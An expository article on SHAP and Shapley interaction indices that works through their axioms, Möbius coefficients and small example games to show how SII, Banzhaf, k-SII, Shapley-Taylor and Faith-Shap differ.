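# Shapley interaction indices and why they become too expensive for long inputs

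## What SHAP measures and what it averages away

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) explains single predictions of a machine-learning model. It divides the model's output for one input among the parts of that input, such as the words of a sentence or the columns of a table, and gives each part one number. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They took the rule for dividing the output from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how players might share what they earn together. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953.

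Shapley interaction indices extend SHAP from single parts of the input to pairs and larger groups. They are useful because models often respond to combinations. In a film review, whether "fails" is negative depends on whether "never" comes before it, and one number per word cannot record that dependence. Several interaction indices are in use, with different rules for summarising the same underlying effects. They all use the model's output for subsets of the input, and an input with n parts has 2^n subsets, which is why the indices require so much computation for long inputs.

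### Features, masks and the value function

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) explains the set-up with a review sentence, "Her acting never fails to impress", which a language model has to classify as positive or negative. Each of its six words is a feature, a unit of the input that can be kept or masked. A feature could also be a whole sentence, an image patch or a table column. Masking a feature hides it from the model, here by replacing the word with a placeholder token. A coalition is a set of features left visible while the rest are masked. Six words allow 64 coalitions, from the empty one to the full sentence.

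The value function v(S) gives the model's output as a number when the model receives only the features in the coalition S. For the review, Kang and colleagues use the logit of the positive class, which is the raw score before the model converts it into a probability. A model that writes free text returns no such score, so for question answering they hide part of the input and measure the probability the model then assigns to its original answer. Evaluating v on one coalition requires one model call. Other explanation methods also use functions like v. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) brought 26 explanation methods into one framework, and each relies on a function defined on groups of features.

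Masking "never" in the review sentence leaves "Her acting [MASK] fails to impress" and changes the score from positive to negative. Kang and colleagues point out that methods that score features one at a time then assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". The total may be right, but a reader who takes the individual scores literally will conclude that "fails" is a word of praise.

The attributions also depend on the mask. Tables have no placeholder token, so a common substitute is a fixed reference value, or baseline, such as zero or the column's mean or median. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely offer a neutral baseline and that the choice can fundamentally change the attributions. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that solve physical equations, compared a baseline of zero with the mean of each sample. The score for how well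 the explanations fitted the model hardly changed, but the two attribution maps for the same fluid-flow sample differed greatly. A good fit therefore does not determine which baseline to use, and the paper recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution.

A related problem with text is choosing which units to remove. *TabSHAP* (2026), which feeds table rows to a language model as text, gives the example of "Age: 50". Deleting the token "5" leaves "Age: 0", and the model's response to that absurd age reveals little about the importance of the real one, so the method removes whole fields at a time. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces each hidden word with a mask token, arguing that this avoids the artificial signals that zero or average values can create, such as uniform grey or black dots in an image. That seems safe if the model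 was trained with the token, but less so otherwise.

### The Shapley value

Once v is fixed, the Shapley value follows from a simple thought experiment. Start with every feature masked and reveal the features one at a time, in random order. Credit each feature with the change in v at the moment of its arrival. The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it in these terms, as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. As a formula, the value of feature i is

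φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark denotes the factorial. The right-hand bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the amount it adds when it joins S. The left-hand bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features of S arrive before i. There are n! orders in all; the features of S can come first in |S|! different sequences, and the features that follow i can line up in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences.

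With three features, the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the two single-feature coalitions, and 1/3 for joining the other two features together. With n features, each coalition size receives the same total weight, 1/n. There are far more medium-sized coalitions than very small or very large ones, so each medium-sized coalition gets little weight.

Game theorists justify this average with four axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the total, v(all) − v(none). Symmetry requires equal values for two features that add the same amount to every coalition. The null-feature axiom requires a value of zero for any feature that never changes the output. Additivity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's value under it is the sum of its values under those two. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies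 all four. Shapley names symmetry, efficiency and additivity; later treatments usually state the null-feature condition separately. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list, which notably includes consistency. This condition requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, the feature's value must not fall.

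SHAP applies the Shapley value to model predictions. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. When no features are known, v is the average prediction over the data, and the SHAP values add up to the difference between that average and the prediction being explained. Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so the expectation has to be approximated. The usual approximation treats the features as independent and fills in the missing ones with values from other data points. A cruder one also treats the model as linear and fills them in with averages.

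These choices weaken the appeal to uniqueness. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object that the axioms single out one division only once v is fixed, and practitioners define v in many ways that give very different results. Some of these definitions credit features that the model never uses. Suppose a model outputs the value of column A, and column B is an exact copy of A. Under Lundberg and Lee's conditional expectation, each column receives half the credit, because knowing B is as good as knowing A. If v instead fills a hidden column with independent values, B receives no credit, yet both divisions satisfy every axiom.

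### Two models with the same values

The middle column of the table shows an example game with three features, where v(12) is the value of the coalition of features 1 and 2, and so on. The right-hand column shows a different, additive model, in which features 1, 2 and 3 contribute 6, 4 and 2 regardless of which other features are visible.

| Visible features | The game | The additive model |
|---|---|---|
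| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 12 | 12 |

In the game, feature 1 has an effect on its own. Feature 2 has an effect only when feature 1 is present, and feature 3 only when both of the others are. Three features can be added in six orders, few enough to list the credit each feature gets in every order.

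| Order of arrival | Credit to 1 | Credit to 2 | Credit to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The Shapley values of the game are 6, 4 and 2. In the additive model each feature receives the same credit in every order, so its Shapley values are also 6, 4 and 2. SHAP therefore gives identical results for the two models, even though their outputs match only for the empty and full coalitions. Masking feature 2 alone lowers the additive model's output from 12 to 8, a loss equal to the feature's SHAP value of 4, but lowers the game's output from 12 to 2.

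SHAP averages away the spread within each column of credits. Feature 3's credit is 6 in two orders and 0 in the other four, so it never equals its average of 2. The spread comes from interaction, since in an additive model a feature's credit is the same in every order.

A simple formula can produce the same effect as a contrived table. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the function f = X1 + 2·X2·X3, with independent features that average zero and an input at which all of them equal 1. The output is 3, and every feature receives a Shapley value of 1. But hiding X2 or X3 lowers the output by 2, while hiding X1 lowers it by only 1. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a starker case, in which each of d features receives the share f(x)/d regardless of its own value. This happens when f is a product of independent features that average zero,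 because its expected value is zero if any factor is unknown. The whole output is then a joint effect of all d features, which SHAP divides equally among them.

*What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, an introduction to the shapiq software package for computing interactions, gives a more everyday example. A model of Californian house prices uses longitude and latitude as two of its features. For a house near San Francisco with a predicted price of $454,000, both receive positive SHAP values. When the explanation also includes pairs of features, longitude keeps a large effect of its own, which reflects closeness to the ocean, but latitude's own effect vanishes. All of latitude's credit came from its combination with longitude, because the two together specify the house's location.

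SHAP is still correct for models without interactions. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved this for generalized additive models, which are sums of possibly curved functions of single features. SHAP recovers those functions exactly, even when the features are statistically dependent, as long as v sets the visible features by intervention rather than conditioning on them. They also trained such a model on census data about travel and ran the standard SHAP software on it. The estimated values for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's true curve. However, SHAP values alone don't show whether a model is additive in this way.

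### Discrete derivatives

To see an interaction one has to ask a question about two features at once: does the presence of feature 1 change what feature 2 adds? In the game, with feature 3 masked, feature 2 adds 4 when feature 1 is visible (from 2 to 6) and nothing when it is not. The difference, 4, is the discrete derivative of the pair {1,2} at the empty coalition. Written out,

v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none) = 6 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 4.

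The subtraction removes what each feature does alone, and the final term corrects for having subtracted the starting level twice. The same calculation with feature 3 visible throughout gives

v(123) − v(13) − v(23) + v(3) = 12 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 10.

So features 1 and 2 interact more strongly when feature 3 is visible. The other two pairs interact only when the remaining feature is visible. The derivative for features 1 and 3 is 0 when feature 2 is masked and 6 when it is visible, and the derivative for features 2 and 3 is 0 when feature 1 is masked and 6 when it is visible.

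For a group S of any size and a coalition T that contains no member of S, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give the general definition in its current form:

Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L), summed over all subsets L of S.

The discrete derivative starts with the value when all of S is added to T, subtracts the values with one member of S missing, adds back those with two missing, and continues with alternating signs. For a single feature, it reduces to the marginal contribution, so the Shapley value is an average of discrete derivatives. The number of features in S is the order of the interaction.

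For the triple {1,2,3}, the only possible T is the empty coalition, and the derivative is 12 − 6 − 2 − 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 6. This equals 10 − 4, the change in the pair's derivative when feature 3 is added. In general, a third-order derivative measures how much a third feature changes the interaction between two others, just as a second-order derivative measures how much one feature changes the effect of another.

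### Möbius coefficients and the equal split

A pair in an input of n features has one discrete derivative for every coalition of the remaining n − 2, which is already too many to read for a sentence of moderate length. One way to organise them is to keep only the derivatives at the empty coalition. Their name is Möbius coefficients, or Harsanyi dividends after the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced them into game theory. With μ(S) for the coefficient of the group S,

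μ(S) = Δ_S(none) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L), summed over all subsets L of S.

The coefficient is the part of the output that appears only when all members of the group are present. To calculate it, we start with single features and work up to larger groups, each time subtracting what the smaller subgroups already contribute. In the game, feature 1 alone yields 2, so μ(1) = 2, while μ(2) and μ(3) are 0. Features 1 and 2 together yield 6, of which feature 1 accounts for 2, so μ(12) = 4. Features 1 and 3 yield 2, all from feature 1, so μ(13) = 0, and μ(23) is also 0. All three features yield 12, of which the smaller groups account for 2 + 4, so μ(123) = 6.

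The coefficients of all groups inside a coalition add up to v for that coalition, so the game's eight coefficients hold the same information as its eight values. The coefficient for the empty group is v(none), which is 0 here. The other discrete derivatives are also sums of coefficients. For example, the pair {1,2} has derivative 10 when feature 3 is present because μ(12) + μ(123) = 4 + 6.

The Shapley values follow by an equal split. Each coefficient goes in equal parts to the members of its group:

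- Feature 1 receives all of μ(1), half of μ(12) and a third of μ(123): 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.
- Feature 2 receives half of μ(12) and a third of μ(123): 2 + 2 = 4.
- Feature 3 receives a third of μ(123): 2.

The parts are equal because the 6 units that need all three features appear when the last of the three arrives, and in a random order each feature is last equally often. The axioms also imply equal parts. In a game that is worth some amount when a certain group is complete and nothing otherwise, features outside the group are null and get zero, members are interchangeable and must get equal values, and by efficiency those values add up to the amount. Every game is a sum of such games, one for each coefficient, so additivity fixes its Shapley values. This also proves that the axioms allow only one rule.

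Bordt and von Luxburg show that the equal split holds for any model with a suitable value function, and conclude that one cannot tell from individual Shapley values whether a model consists of main effects or of complex interactions. Three features have seven coefficients besides the one for the empty group, but only three Shapley values. The additive model has coefficients of 6, 4 and 2 for the single features and 0 for everything else, while the game has 2 for a single feature, 4 for a pair and 6 for the triple. Both have Shapley values of 6, 4 and 2. A feature can also have a Shapley value of zero while taking part in strong interactions. If its only nonzero coefficients are 4 for one pair and −4 for another, its shares of 2 and −2 cancel.

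The equal split explains the review sentence, at least in outline. In an invented example, "never" alone lowers the score by 2, "fails" alone lowers it by 3, and the pair has a coefficient of 9, so the two words together raise the score by 4. SHAP splits the 9 equally, so "never" receives −2 + 4.5 = 2.5 and "fails" receives −3 + 4.5 = 1.5. Both values are positive although each word alone lowers the score, which is the pattern Kang and colleagues describe.

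Bordt and von Luxburg measure how much interaction a model contains by the average size of its feature groups, weighting each group by the absolute value of its coefficient and averaging the result over the data. An additive model scores 1. The three-feature game, taken as a single input, scores (1·2 + 2·4 + 3·6) / 12, or about 2.3. They applied the measure to four kinds of classifier on four data sets with few features and found that interactions were common, but that their amount varied widely and did not predict accuracy. On the more complex data sets, some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the additive one. But the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by looking at the most similar known cases, showed very high degrees of interaction and tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

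### Synergy and redundancy

When two features each raise the output, a positive interaction means that together they raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects (synergy), as features 1 and 2 do in the game. A negative interaction means that their contributions overlap (redundancy). The copied column from earlier is completely redundant. If column A and its copy B each raise the expected prediction by 5 on their own, together they still raise it by only 5, so the pair's coefficient is 5 − 5 − 5 = −5.

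Both can occur in one game. Shapley analysed a market in which some traders own a right glove, others own a left glove, and a matched pair sells for one dollar. If two traders own right gloves and one owns a left glove, each right glove has a coefficient of 1 with the left glove, because neither is worth anything without its match. The group of all three has a coefficient of −1, because the left glove can be paired with only one of the right gloves. The equal split gives each owner of a right glove 1/2 − 1/3, about 17 cents, and the owner of the left glove 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3, about 67 cents. These amounts match Shapley's published table.

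When the separate effects are negative, a positive coefficient can mean either redundancy or reversal. If two words each lower a sentiment score by 3, and together still lower it by only 3, they are redundant in the everyday sense, yet the pair's coefficient is −3 + 3 + 3 = 3. In the example with invented scores for "never" and "fails", the coefficient is positive because one word reverses the meaning of the other. In every case, the sign shows whether the joint effect is above or below the sum of the separate effects.

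The discrete derivative of a pair can also depend on which other players are present. In the glove market, a right glove and the left glove have a discrete derivative of 1 when the other right glove is absent and 0 when it is present. The two right gloves have a derivative of 0 without the left glove and −1 with it. A single number for a pair has to combine these values, and the result depends on the weight each coalition receives.

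## How the main interaction indices differ

An interaction index combines a group's discrete derivatives into one number, and the indices in use differ mainly in how they weight those derivatives. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, examined how far axioms like Shapley's determine the weights. Three such axioms extend easily to groups but don't fully determine the weights. Each index adds its own requirement to do so, and most of the dispute is about those requirements.

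### What the shared axioms leave open

Linearity, an extension of Shapley's additivity, requires that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its index values are the same weighted sum of theirs. Symmetry requires that renaming the features changes only the names attached to the values. The dummy axiom requires that if a feature adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, its own value equals that amount and any larger group containing it receives zero.

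Grabisch and Roubens proved that every index satisfying these axioms has the form

I(S) = Σ p(s, t) · Δ_S(T), summed over all coalitions T that contain no member of S,

where s and t are the sizes of S and T. Linearity makes I(S) a weighted sum of the model's outputs. The dummy axiom then forces the weights to alternate in sign, because the sum has to cancel whenever a member of S is a dummy, and the alternating signs turn the outputs into discrete derivatives. Symmetry gives coalitions of equal size the same weight. The numbers p(s, t) remain free. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, call indices of this form cardinal interaction indices, and they describe the search for a unique Shapley interaction index as an open research question.

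Together with the other axioms, efficiency determines unique values for single features but not for groups. As in the proof that the Shapley value is unique, it is enough to consider a model that outputs 1 when all r features of a group R are visible, and 0 otherwise. Any group with a member outside R gets zero, and groups of the same size inside R get equal values.

If the index covers single features only, there is one unknown, and efficiency sets it to 1/r. If it also covers pairs, there are two unknowns, x for each feature and y for each pair, but efficiency still gives only one equation. With r = 3 the equation is 3x + 3y = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. One of them is x = 1/3 and y = 0, the ordinary SHAP values with a zero for every pair. An index can therefore satisfy linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency while scoring every interaction as zero.

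### SII and the Banzhaf interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens added a recursive axiom to select one index. For a pair, it requires the interaction between features 1 and 2 to equal the value of feature 1 when feature 2 is always visible, minus its value when feature 2 is always masked. The same rule derives triples from pairs, and so on, so the values of single features determine all the interactions.

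In the three-feature game with Möbius coefficients μ(1) = 2, μ(12) = 4 and μ(123) = 6, when feature 2 is always visible, feature 1 adds 6 if it is revealed before feature 3 and 12 if it is revealed after, so its Shapley value is 9. When feature 2 is masked, feature 1's Shapley value is 2. The pair {1,2} therefore gets 9 − 2 = 7.

If the single features receive their Shapley values, the only index that meets all these conditions is the Shapley interaction index, or SII:

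The Shapley interaction index of a set of inputs S is SII(S) = Σ [ t! · (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)! ] · Δ_S(T), where the sum runs over all sets T of inputs outside S. Here n is the total number of inputs, s and t are the sizes of S and T, and Δ_S(T) is the interaction among the inputs in S when the inputs in T are also present.

In Möbius coefficients, with r for the size of R,

SII(S) = Σ μ(R) / (r − s + 1), over all groups R that contain S.

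The weights, like Shapley's, come from averaging over random orderings. We merge the members of S into one feature, add it and the other features in random order, and average the discrete derivative at the point where the merged feature arrives. In the game, the merged pair {1,2} is equally likely to arrive before feature 3, when the derivative is 4, or after it, when the derivative is 10, so the average is again 7.

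The Banzhaf interaction index follows from the same recursive axiom but starts from the Banzhaf value, which gives all coalitions equal weight:

Banzhaf(S) = Σ Δ_S(T) / 2^(n − s), over all T outside S,

Banzhaf(S) = Σ μ(R) / 2^(r − s), over all R that contain S.

The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency instead of efficiency, so Banzhaf values generally don't add up to the output. 2-efficiency requires that if two features are merged into one, the merged feature receives the sum of their separate values. Shapley values generally violate this condition.

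Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal (2006), in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, describe the recursive axiom as technical and "tailor-made", and derive both indices without it. Their replacement axiom concerns features that have no effect until all of them are present. Such features behave like a single feature, so their interaction should equal the value of the feature formed by merging them. This axiom is easier to accept than the recursive one, although the two are equivalent given the other axioms.

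Fujimoto and colleagues also give a common form for indices whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Each of these indices is the average discrete derivative of S when a number x is drawn between 0 and 1 and each feature outside S is independently unmasked with probability x. SII draws x uniformly, the Banzhaf index always uses x = 1/2, and the Möbius coefficient always uses x = 0. The term μ(R) contributes only when the other r − s members of R are all unmasked, which happens with probability x^(r − s). Its weight is therefore 1/(r − s + 1) in SII, where x^(r − s) is averaged over a uniform x, and 1/2^(r − s) in the Banzhaf index.

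### Three indices that add up to the output

In the three-feature game, the SII values of the single features are their Shapley values, 6, 4 and 2, which already add up to the full output of 12. The pairs add another 7, 3 and 3, bringing the total to 25. Grabisch and Roubens would not have considered this a defect, since they did not require interactions to add up to any particular total and remarked that the interaction of a single player has no intuitive meaning. But a reader who wants to divide the prediction into parts cannot use SII values directly.

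Bordt and von Luxburg correct the total without adding an axiom. Their n-Shapley values, here called k-SII, keep the SII values of the highest order k and adjust the lower orders:

k-SII(S) = Σ B_j · SII(S ∪ J), over all groups J outside S with j ≤ k − s members.

The empty group is one of the groups J, and B_j is the j-th Bernoulli number, from a standard sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0. These are the numbers that make the values add up. At order 2, each feature keeps its Shapley value minus half the SII values of its pairs. Feature 1 gets 6 − (7 + 3)/2 = 1, feature 2 gets 4 − (7 + 3)/2 = −1, and feature 3 gets 2 − (3 + 3)/2 = −1. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the Möbius form is

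k-SII(S) = μ(S) + Σ c · μ(R), over all R that contain S and have more than k members,

c = [ 1 / (r − s + 1) ] · Σ C(r − s + 1, j) · B_j, for j from 0 to k − s.

If k equals the number of features, no R is large enough to be included in the second sum, so k-SII returns the Möbius coefficients. In the game at order 3, the values for the pairs become 4, 0 and 0, those for the single features become 2, 0 and 0, and the triple's value is 6.

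The Shapley-Taylor index comes from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. It replaces the recursive axiom with efficiency and an interaction distribution axiom. If a model responds only when all features of a group R are present, then any smaller group inside R must receive zero, unless it has the top order k. Effects too large for the explanation can therefore go only to groups of order k, and symmetry divides them equally:

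Shapley-Taylor(S) = μ(S), if s < k,

Shapley-Taylor(S) = (k/n) · Σ Δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, t), over all T outside S, if s = k.

In Möbius coefficients, the second line becomes Σ μ(R) / C(r, k), over all R that contain S. The index is also the average, over random orders of the features, of the derivative of S at the coalition of features that arrive before every member of S. Feature 3 arrives before both features 1 and 2 in a third of all orders, so the pair {1,2} gets 10/3 + 2·4/3 = 6. The index is named after the Taylor series, which describes a function by its derivatives at one point plus a remainder. Here the point is the fully masked input, and the groups of order k make up the remainder.

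Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a different property of the Shapley value. Among all additive explanations that match the model on the empty and full coalitions, the Shapley values have the smallest weighted squared error on the other coalitions. Faith-Shap extends this to sums that include groups up to order k. It chooses the values E(L) that minimise

Σ w(S) · [ v(S) − Σ E(L) ]², where the inner sum runs over all L inside S with at most k members,

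subject to an exact match on the empty and full coalitions. The weight is w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]. Among all indices that come from such a weighted fit, this is the only one that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. Its Möbius form is

Faith-Shap(S) = μ(S) + (−1)^(k − s) · [ s / (k + s) ] · C(k, s) · Σ [ C(r − 1, k) / C(r + k − 1, k + s) ] · μ(R),

where the sum again covers all R that contain S and have more than k members. For groups of order k, Tsai and colleagues also give a formula in discrete derivatives:

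Faith-Shap(S) = [ (2k − 1)! / ((k − 1)!)² ] · Σ [ (k + t − 1)! · (n − t − 1)! / (n + k − 1)! ] · Δ_S(T), where the sum runs over all sets T outside S.

A simple formula of this kind for the lower orders is not known, as Fumagalli and colleagues note.

For the three-feature game, the order-2 values are as follows.

| Index | Features 1, 2, 3 | Pairs {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 6, 4, 2 | 7, 3, 3 | 25 |
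| Banzhaf | 5.5, 3.5, 1.5 | 7, 3, 3 | 23.5 |
| k-SII | 1, −1, −1 | 7, 3, 3 | 12 |
| Faith-Shap | 1, −1, −1 | 7, 3, 3 | 12 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2, 0, 0 | 6, 2, 2 | 12 |

When there is only one feature outside each pair, SII, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap all give the pair's two derivatives equal weight. Shapley-Taylor instead gives two thirds of the weight to the derivative at the empty coalition.

The three indices whose values add up to 12 each give a group S its own Möbius coefficient plus, possibly, a share of the coefficients of groups larger than k. If a model has no interactions above order k, all three therefore return the Möbius coefficients. Bordt and von Luxburg proved a corresponding result for generalized additive models with interactions up to order k. The choice among these indices matters only when the model has interactions above order k, which the explanation doesn't list.

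Both indices also give the SHAP values if we divide each pair's value equally between its members. Feature 1, for example, gets 1 + 3.5 + 1.5 = 6 under k-SII and 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 under Shapley-Taylor. This works for any index that satisfies the four axioms, because an equal split produces single-feature values that also satisfy them, and only the Shapley values do.

### A model that needs all four features

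All five indices differ on a slightly larger example, a model that outputs 1 when all four of its features are visible and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero Möbius coefficient is μ(1234) = 1, so each index value equals the weight the index gives that coefficient.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total of 4 features and 6 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 |
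| k-SII, order 2 | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |

The pair {1,2} has a discrete derivative of 1 when features 3 and 4 are both visible, and 0 otherwise, so its index value is the probability that both are visible. The Banzhaf index makes each feature visible with probability 1/2, which gives 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. SII treats the pair as a single player alongside features 3 and 4. Each of these three players is equally likely to arrive last, so the value is 1/3. Shapley-Taylor divides the output equally among the six pairs, giving each 1/6. The top-order weights of Faith-Shap correspond to making each feature visible with a shared probability x, drawn from a distribution with density 6x(1 − x). This density favours half-visible inputs over nearly empty or nearly full ones. The index value is the average of x² under that density,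 which is 3/10.

The three indices that add up to 1 also imply predictions for partly masked inputs. Each prediction is the sum of the values of all visible features and all pairs of visible features.

| Visible features | Model | k-SII | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

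Under Faith-Shap's weighting, the total squared error is about 0.138 for Faith-Shap, 0.146 for k-SII and 0.271 for Shapley-Taylor. Plain SHAP values have an error of 0.813. Faith-Shap has the smallest error by construction, but its margin over k-SII is small here. Shapley-Taylor is exact when one feature is visible and worst when three are.

### What negative single-feature values mean

In the four-feature model, revealing a feature never lowers the output, whichever other features are visible. Yet k-SII gives each feature −1/4 and Faith-Shap gives each −1/5. The six pair values are positive and add up to more than 1, the output for the full input. The negative single-feature values bring the total back to 1 and do not measure a harmful effect.

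Raising the order moves the offset to larger groups. At order 3, k-SII gives each of the four features 0, each pair −1/6 and each triple 1/2. The pairs are now negative, although no pair in this model is redundant. At order 4 the offsets disappear, and only the group of four has a nonzero value. A negative value below the top order can therefore come from the model or from the cut-off, and the explanation alone does not show which.

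The offsets grow with the size of the hidden interaction, but at different rates. For a model that needs all of r features, with r greater than 2, order-2 k-SII gives each feature 1/r − 1/2, while Faith-Shap gives each −2(r − 2) / [r(r + 1)]. With r = 10, these values are −0.4 and about −0.15. The ten feature values then add up to −4 under k-SII and the pair values to 5, compared with about −1.5 and 2.5 under Faith-Shap. As r increases, the k-SII sums grow in magnitude without limit, while the Faith-Shap sums approach −2 and 3. Order-2 k-SII can therefore produce large positive and negative numbers that mostly cancel when a long input contains large interactions.

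Shapley-Taylor has no such offsets. When the maximum interaction order is greater than one, its value for a single feature is exactly the change in the model's output when that feature is revealed and all others stay hidden.

### The case against SII

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that SII inflates interactions. Their first example is a model with three features that each contribute 1, plus an amount c when all three are present. They would expect each feature to have a main effect of 1 and the three pairs to share c equally, as they do under Shapley-Taylor. SII instead gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2. The inflation grows with the number of interacting features. For a model that outputs 1 only when all n features are present, and 0 otherwise, the SII values of the pairs add up to n/2.

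They also consider the correction that k-SII makes at order 2, and object that it can give main effects the wrong sign. Their paper states the corrected main effect in the first example as 1 − c/3, but the definition it uses gives 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6. The objection still holds, but the main effect turns negative when c exceeds 6, not 3.

The majority function, which outputs 1 when at least half of the features are visible, seems to be a stronger case against SII. With three features, SII gives every pair zero and the triple −2, while Shapley-Taylor gives each single feature zero and each pair 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues find the Shapley-Taylor values reasonable because no feature can produce a majority alone. As the number of features grows, the sum of all SII values diverges and keeps changing sign, even though the output never exceeds 1.

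For a model that outputs 1 when at least two of its three features are visible and 0 otherwise, SII gives every pair zero because it averages synergy and redundancy. A pair's discrete derivative is 1 when the third feature is masked, because both features are needed for a majority, and −1 when it is visible, because either one is enough. Faith-Shap also gives every pair zero, and it gives each feature 1/3. It therefore predicts 1/3 for one visible feature and 2/3 for two, where the model outputs 0 and 1. Shapley-Taylor predicts 0 and 1/3. Its squared error under the Faith-Shap weighting is twice as large, so Faith-Shap predicts this model better without any interactions than Shapley-Taylor does using only interactions.

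Fujimoto and colleagues also warn that pairs within a larger group may interact strongly even when the group's index value is zero. For a triple, zero means that the three members have no joint effect on average beyond the effects of their smaller subgroups.

### The case against Shapley-Taylor

Tsai and colleagues mainly criticize the interaction distribution axiom. Below the top order, Shapley-Taylor uses only inputs in which almost everything is masked. For a sentence and k = 2, a word's value depends on the model's output when every other word is masked, and such an input may be quite unlike anything the model normally receives. The pairs are assigned whatever the single-word values leave unexplained.

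Their example is a team drawn from 11 people. A team of one or none earns nothing. A larger team earns 1 per member, minus a penalty p for each pair, because any two people may fail to cooperate. We would expect each person's value to be near 1 and each pair's value to be near −p. The table shows the order-2 values for p = 0.1 and the earnings they predict for teams of one and five.

| | Each person | Each pair | Team of one | Team of five |
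|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | | | 0 | 4 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | 3.84 |
| k-SII | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Tsai and colleagues did not include k-SII, but its values follow from their SII values of 0.5 and 0. Shapley-Taylor gives pairs a positive interaction although every pair reduces the team's earnings. Since people earn nothing alone, the pairs' values must add up to the full team's earnings of 5.5. With p = 0.2, the full team earns zero and every Shapley-Taylor value is zero, even though all teams of two to ten people earn something. The example also shows that k-SII can fit much worse than Faith-Shap, which was not apparent from the four-feature model.

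A second example reverses the situation. Each member of a family decides whether to manage a wind turbine, and building several turbines brings a discount, so Tsai and colleagues expect a positive interaction. But the sign depends on the index. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.07 and the Banzhaf index gives 0.09, while SII gives −0.12 and Shapley-Taylor gives −0.29.

Both examples suit Faith-Shap, since each is close to a smooth function of team size with an exception at the smallest teams. Faith-Shap in effect smooths over the exception, predicting 0.95 for a person working alone, who actually earns nothing. Shapley-Taylor is exact in this case, so the criticism of it is much weaker if the behaviour of nearly empty coalitions matters most.

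Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their Shapley-Taylor index. Its top-order values mix effects of order k with effects of higher order, and raising k reduces this mixing but makes the explanation longer. They applied the index to a hundred test sentences for a sentiment classifier and found some readable interactions. For example, the negation in "won't be disappointed" had an interaction equal to 0.778 of the total change in the output. This suggests that Shapley-Taylor can find sensible word pairs, but it is weak evidence for preferring it to the other indices, because they did not run those on the same sentences.

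### Adding up or predicting

Efficiency constrains an explanation only at the empty coalition and the full input. In the team example with p = 0.2, a list of zeros satisfies efficiency but describes none of the teams in between. Users who want to know how the output changes when they remove some words or columns need an explanation that is accurate on those partial inputs, and I see no reason to expect this from efficiency alone.

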